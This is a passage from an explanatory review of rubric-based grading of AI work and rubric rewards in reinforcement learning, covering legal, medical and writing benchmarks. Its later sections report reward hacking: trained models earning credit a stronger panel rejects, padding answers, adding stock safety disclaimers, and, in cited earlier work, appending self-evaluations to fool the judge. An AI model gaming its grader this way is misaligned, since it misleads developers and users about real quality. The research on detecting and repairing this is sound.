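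*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early trials, detailed rubrics for each project often failed to capture whether an AI system had completed it. Work could technically satisfy the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Instead of rubrics, it uses three human evaluators per project, who decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work in place of the professional's original.

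Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept the work, but this is weak evidence of reliability. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI systems and could also declare a tie, they agreed on 56.9% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

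In the PRBench paper, Akyürek and colleagues incorrectly list the Remote Labor Index as an example of rubric-based grading, shortly after claiming that rubrics provide objectivity and style-neutrality. Earlier in the paper, they correctly say that the index needs costly human experts as judges. The mistake is surprising because Scale AI helped develop both benchmarks. It also matters for the argument, because the researchers who built the Remote Labor Index found rubrics inadequate for some kinds of professional work.

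### Attorneys ranking answers of known quality

Choosing overall judgement over a rubric doesn't prove that it is better. Yang and colleagues tested whether it is with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, and 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate, by instructing it to vary the analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

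Each lawyer used Harvey's expert-written rubrics on some tasks and pairwise comparison on others. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgements favouring the better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

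The two measures of success give very different impressions because the rank correlation pools about 17 lawyers for each task. An individual lawyer's comparison favoured the intended answer only two-thirds of the time, but if 17 people each independently have a 67% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling doesn't help the rubric scores much, because they reflect so little of the intended difference in quality. When the researchers compared two quality levels on a single criterion, the answers earned the same number of points about three-quarters of the time.

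The rubrics may have been too coarse for this test. One had only two criteria, compared with at least ten in PRBench and an average of 150 in *BankerToolBench*. All the answers also came from the same model, so they probably contained many of the same facts and differed mainly in how thoroughly they discussed them. Nagl similarly objects that real answers differ in which legal issues they address, a difference rubrics are good at detecting. No one independently established that the excellent answers were better. When GPT-5.4 compared adjacent levels, it preferred the higher one in only 67–69% of cases.

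The largest complication is answer length. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and a grader who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, Claude rewrote the lower-quality answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and twelve of the original lawyers repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new versions. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

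Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model, in which L is the advantage associated with being longer and Q is everything else:

original preference = 50% + Q + L

preference after the reversal = 50% + Q − L

The two results give L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length is associated with 66% of the original advantage over chance. The model predicts that the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the answers had been equally long. That isn't much higher than the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures come from different sets of comparisons and the lawyers didn't apply the rubrics to the longer answers.

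The rewritten answers may have gained useful content along with words, so the lawyers weren't necessarily biased. The calculation also assumes that an excellent answer gains as much from being the longer of the two as it loses from being the shorter. Even so, the follow-up makes it hard to treat the original result as proof that overall judgement captures subtle legal quality, because much of what the lawyers noticed may have been visible to someone with no legal training.

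The rubric scores varied little with length, but this does little to defend the rubrics because the scores also varied little with quality. The bankers' results probably differed for several reasons, including the number of criteria, the fact that financial models are easier to check, and the larger differences between the AI models whose work the bankers compared.

Graders can also combine rubrics with pairwise comparison. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, the judge sees the rubric while comparing an AI system's work with an expert's on GDPval tasks. The judge uses the rubric as a reminder of what to check, with no fixed rule for adding up the points. Three judges agreed with each other in 72–77% of cases, but this doesn't show whether an expert would agree with them. Nagl cites a study of four American law-school exams in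 which GPT-5's grades followed the professor's more closely when it had the professor's rubric. Adding pairwise comparison didn't improve the match further.

### Sound answers that the rubric did not foresee

Rubrics and professionals can also disagree when a good answer takes an unexpected route. Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a legal solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate supports it consistently with weighty reasons. A defensible but poorly argued solution can still earn fewer points than a strong one. An examiner also may not penalise the same error again in later steps that follow from it.

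This rule can be hard to apply with a rubric. Suppose an exam gives 4 points for deciding whether two companies made a contract and 6 points for deciding whether one of them broke it. A candidate argues defensibly that the companies never made a contract, so the question of breach doesn't arise. If the examiner keeps the total at 10, she can't score above 40%. If the examiner reduces the total to 4, she can get full marks for much less work. The rubric needs separate criteria for her line of argument that require a comparable amount of work.

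*BankerToolBench* has a similar problem. Its prompts deliberately leave some methods and assumptions to the agent, as a senior banker's request would. Yet one criterion requires earnings per share of about $2.70, $3.74 and $4.74 in three successive years, to within five cents. If the prompt left open any assumption behind those figures, a banker who made a different reasonable choice would miss them, and perhaps other figures that depend on them.

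Some evidence suggests that language-model judges handle defensible answers badly when they depart from the expected one. On a German benchmark described by Nagl, a judge given a model solution and ten general criteria disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about conclusions reached by a different line of reasoning. In a study of the Thai bar exam, three examiners graded 15 essays and agreed much better where the grading regulation gave explicit guidance. On a point where the regulation was silent, 22 of 26 language-model judges gave scores at or near those of the majority of examiners. None of the 26 reproduced the minority examiner's reading, which was also defensible.

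The study shows that agreement among judges can hide a real disagreement among professionals, since the judges' scores alone wouldn't reveal that one of the qualified Thai examiners had read the rules differently. It doesn't show that rubric-based judges reject alternative solutions, because the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer, not about a candidate's unusual solution, and the judges used a model answer and general rules instead of a detailed rubric.

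One reply is to write the alternatives into the rubric. Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument, whichever conclusion it supports, and adding separate paths where an early decision changes what the candidate must discuss next. A judge should also be able to mark a criterion as not applicable or uncertain. In the New Hampshire case, the 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe* could instead go to any answer that cites a suitable precedent for the right to record the police.

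That change would be fairer to lawyers who rely on other cases, but the criterion would no longer be self-contained, because the judge would need legal knowledge to decide whether a precedent is suitable. An expert could list several acceptable cases, but would eventually leave one out. Benchmark makers can also reduce the number of defensible answers by making the question more specific. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged experts to indicate the jurisdiction in their questions partly for this reason. But an overly specific question no longer tests the judgement a professional needs when a client's instructions are vague.

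Another reply is to send unforeseen answers to an expert. Nagl proposes an exam procedure in which the judge flags such answers and the examiner reads every script anyway. The examiner might also award a small share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for a sound solution that the rubric missed, and would have to give a written reason. A benchmark with thousands of answers can't realistically have experts read them all, so it would depend on the flags, and a judge that confidently marks an unusual answer as wrong won't flag it.

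Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader with defensible alternative solutions. Such a test would be fairly simple for PRBench. Several experienced defence lawyers who hadn't seen the rubric could write memos on the New Hampshire case, and other lawyers could judge whether they would file them. If memos that the lawyers would file scored poorly, the lost points would show which criteria require one good strategy when others are also good.

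## What happens when models are trained to score well on rubrics

Faults in a rubric or its judge matter more when developers use the scores to train models. On a benchmark, a model gains undeserved points only if its usual way of answering happens to suit the judge. Training changes how the model answers, so any feature that reliably earns points becomes more common, including features that don't help the reader.

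### How a rubric score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The method works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, although Chen and colleagues note that checking the final answer gives no information about the reasoning behind it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to medical and scientific questions that have no simple check. They chose rubrics partly because of style, writing that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

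The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, had GPT-4o and o3-mini write 7 to 20 self-contained criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

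Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about selling a house. All four state the two-of-five-years rule and say that both dates qualify, so each deserves 15/25 = 0.60. One of them adds that the homeowner should "sell within the next few years", and the judge wrongly accepts this as the August 2027 deadline. That answer scores 0.92. Its advantage is +1.7, while each of the other three has an advantage of −0.6, so the model learns to write the vague sentence. On a benchmark, the same mistake would only have inflated one score.

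Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training on part of HealthBench and testing on 1,000 other conversations from it.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Overall score, guided by a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall score, guided by a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
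| Overall score, guided by the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The rubrics helped, but the reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the largest gain. This fits Lin's finding that judges of exam answers relied mainly on the official answer. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which isn't rubric grading in the strict sense. A single overall score generally worked better than adding up separate yes/no verdicts.

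GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have appeared to improve. But training with rubrics also raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms compared with training with plain overall scores. Exploiting the judge's mistakes can't easily explain that gain.

### When the judge is wrong

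In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, investigated how much of this kind of improvement is real. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with medicine and science rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Throughout, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to separate test questions, but these grades were not used for training.

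Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel was rejecting about two-thirds of the new credits. Starting from a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion didn't help; the rejected share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

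These percentages describe new credits, not the whole score. Some of the increase may reflect slower learning, because random errors make up a larger share of new credits when few real improvements remain. But the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had stopped. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. By these measures, training with the weak judge still produced a better model than the original, but the later part of the training did some harm.

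Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. An answer about a home sale might confirm that October 2026 qualifies but omit January 2027. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. It might infer the two-of-five-years rule from a remark that the homeowner still qualifies. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as "a deadline in 2027" when the criterion required the end of August.

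Atomic criteria should prevent the first type of error. The other two can occur even when a criterion is atomic and self-contained, because they depend on how strictly the judge reads the answer. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges graded all of a question's criteria in one request. Separate requests might not have helped much. In a related test on medical answers, they changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

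The panel is also an imperfect standard. When the researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, at just over 80, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The findings about GPT-4o-mini are more reliable, because it scored only 74.5 in science and 76.3 in medicine.

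A developer who can't afford three expensive judges may have another way to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judge's scores never indicated when to stop.

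In the same experiment, the panel gave the original medical model 0.25 when the model couldn't see the rubric and 0.75 when it could, far more than any amount of training achieved. Self-contained criteria include the facts that earn the points, so a model that has read a benchmark's published rubric could score well above its real ability.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without them. Both methods produced a majority winner for 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model when it used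 the rubrics and the original when it didn't.

The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the change in these ratings from the original model to the trained one, on questions like those used in training and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Questions like those in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
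| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer grew by a factor of 2.8 in this run, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and by a factor of 1.7 on HealthBench. With the weak judge, medical answers grew by a factor of 4.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance between presence and absence criteria is responsible. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, compared with 76.1% and 22.5% on HealthBench. The next table shows how often the model met each kind of criterion before and after training. The last column is the change multiplied by the weight, which estimates how many points each kind contributed to the total gain of about 13.5.

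| What the criterion checks | Weight | Before | After | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
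| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Safety disclaimers accounted for more than a fifth of the gain, although they carried less than a tenth of the rubric's weight. These points are easy to earn because a model can tell almost any patient to consult a doctor. But nearly half the gain came from specific facts, which looks more like the learning the method is supposed to produce.

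Style criteria contributed very little. The trained model seems to have become long-winded mostly because it was earning points for content, as expected when extra claims can earn extra points. Style-neutral grading can therefore still change the style of models trained with it.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain the model with more of the weight on absence criteria. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, so the milder results there fit their explanation, but those results could also reflect the different questions or the fact that the model had trained only on RubricHub's rubrics.

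The judges without rubrics also had some criteria, and these favored brevity. Their instructions listed five of the qualities in the first table, including conciseness, and asked for an overall score. They also told the judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer.

The scale for factual correctness counted errors rather than the share of claims that were false. If 5% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and rates 5 out of 7, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and rates 3. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but had about the same error rate (−0.01). The trained model may therefore have been about as accurate per sentence as the original, although three errors could still do a patient more harm than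 one.

No doctor chose between the two models' answers, so the experiment can't establish which verdict was right. Language models have style preferences, and the judges without rubrics had fewer stated facts to counter them. The researchers also trained only one model in each configuration, so the effect of chance is unknown. However, the result is more credible because it goes against Scale AI's commercial interest in rubrics.

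### Training that made answers shorter

Rubric rewards don't always lead to longer answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones. For each conversation, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average. The reward adds a point for each desirable criterion met, subtracts one for each undesirable criterion met, and divides by the number selected. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues report the average length of the final answers in tokens (words or pieces of words).

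| Reward used in training | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' rubric for each conversation | 425 |
| Health-SCORE criteria | 364 |

One Health-SCORE criterion is that an answer should not be long, redundant or verbose, which presumably explains part of the reduction. But training on the physicians' rubrics also shortened the answers considerably. The type of task may matter. In one example, a user asks the model to put brief notes about a child's ear infection into the standard format of a clinical record. The original model suggested examination findings that weren't in the notes, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. The trained model only rearranged the facts and scored 0.82. When the task is to reorganise information, additions are usually mistakes, and a good rubric will penalise them. A patient's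 open-ended question gives a model more opportunity to earn points by adding things.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues warn that short answers can still contain shortcuts, such as stock phrases and needless disclaimers. Their own list illustrates this risk, since one criterion rewards any answer that suggests consulting a healthcare provider and another rewards headers, bullet points and bold type. They evaluated the trained models with physicians' rubrics but, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, did not report a comparison made without a rubric.

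The choice of judge also affects answer length. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (unrelated to Soumik's paper of the same main title), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, changing only the judge between runs. The original model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training, the average was 3,016 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini, 4,260 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4,742 with GPT-OSS-120B.

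In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge and produced less growth in answer length than GPT-4o-mini, but in this study it produced the most. One possible reason is that the judges here gave an overall score guided by the rubric, which leaves more room for a general preference for long answers than separate yes/no verdicts do. The two studies also started from different models, so finding the cause would take a direct comparison.

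Liu, Harrington and colleagues then added a length penalty to the reward from GPT-4o-mini. The average answer shrank to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut answers off at roughly 4,000 characters, and 43% of answers from the model trained without a penalty hit that limit, so some of the improvement may have come from finishing more answers. Even so, the result suggests much of the extra text was unnecessary.

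### Repairing the reward

A length penalty discourages padding but not short false statements. None of the criteria in the training rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used had a negative weight, although a few rewarded the absence of a fault. They propose adding negative criteria for specific faults or giving more weight to criteria that reward a fault's absence. They also mention earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the researchers added criteria against this. Health-SCORE also includes penalties, but it differs from other rewards in so many ways that its results don't isolate the effect of the penalties.

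Revising the rubric as the model changes can help catch faults that nobody foresaw. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Rezaei and others to draw new criteria from comparisons between answers during training, on the grounds that a fixed rubric can miss behaviour that appears later. Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* presents a similar idea called Dynamic Rubrics.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a model against an automated stand-in for expert judgement. They stop when the model begins to over-optimise, collect new expert feedback on its answers and use it to update the stand-in. This limits how long the model can exploit any particular mistake in the stand-in, provided that the developers notice in time.

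Another approach is to ignore scores that look unreliable. Liu, Harrington and colleagues had two judges rate every answer. If the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale's range, the answer received the average reward of the rest of its group. This made its advantage zero, so the answer had no effect on training.

Training on the average of ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a HealthBench score of 0.307, below the 0.339 from training with the best single judge. Discarding the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini and also giving more weight to whichever judge was more certain. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, but the method still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers.

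It is unclear how much of this gain would recur if the training were repeated. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the researchers tried several cut-offs for the first pair of judges. Discarding 5% of the answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but discarding 2% lowered it to 0.273 and discarding 9% to 0.301. This variation suggests that chance differences between training runs may be as large as the improvement. On GPQA Diamond, where the researchers repeated the training five times, the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

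Discarding disagreements between judges, like taking a panel's vote, can't remove errors that the judges share. Shared errors are likely, since Mahmoud and colleagues found the same types of error in a weak judge and a strong one. Discarding disagreements may also remove useful information, for example when one judge notices dangerous advice that the other misses.

### AI-written prose and expert originals

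Work from Meta in September 2026 suggests that a rubric can strengthen a judge's preference for AI-written prose. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report, the researchers removed a section such as the abstract or introduction from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement within about 15% of the original's length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge.

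In pairwise comparisons, the judges preferred the AI-written section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote it and which model judged it. When the judge instead used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for the task, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

Because length was limited, padding can't explain much of this result, though self-preference could explain some of it. Meta's researchers found that the rubrics tended to penalise human authors for deliberate omissions and reward the models for breadth and fluent prose. A good introduction leaves out details that belong later in the paper, but it loses points for this under a presence criterion. The experienced doctors lost checklist points in a similar way, for skipping questions they didn't need to ask.

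The test doesn't show that expert-written rubrics would fail in the same way. When a model writes criteria for an introduction, it probably lists much the same things that a model would include when writing one. The test also assumes that the published sections were better, which won't be true of every paper. A blind test in *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had a similar result. Its author preferred human-written text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while a model judge did so in only 5%, though the 90% figure reflects one person's taste.

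Meta's remedy, described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), assumes that the expert wrote the better passage. The method learns to generate rubrics that score expert passages as far above a model's attempts as possible. The model then trains on those rubrics, and the cycle repeats until new rubrics no longer show a gap between the two.

Such a rubric might capture what makes expert writing good, or it might detect a model's favourite phrases. In the second case, the model could raise its score by avoiding those phrases without having anything better to say. Either way, the method is no longer style-neutral, because it grades the quality of the prose.

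Novaknown reports that researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics and tested the change on sections from five papers set aside for validation. The revision moved the human sections from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the learned rubrics. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the trained model scored 9.6 on sections of papers but only 4.0 on Wikipedia articles, where GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training.

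Learned rubrics could favour a model that has trained on them, so the blind comparisons by people are more informative. Researchers judged sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to its untrained version 16 times to 2. For short stories, readers preferred it 19 times to 1. These votes suggest that the model's writing improved, but they don't show that it matches the expert authors, because people compared it with the untrained model.
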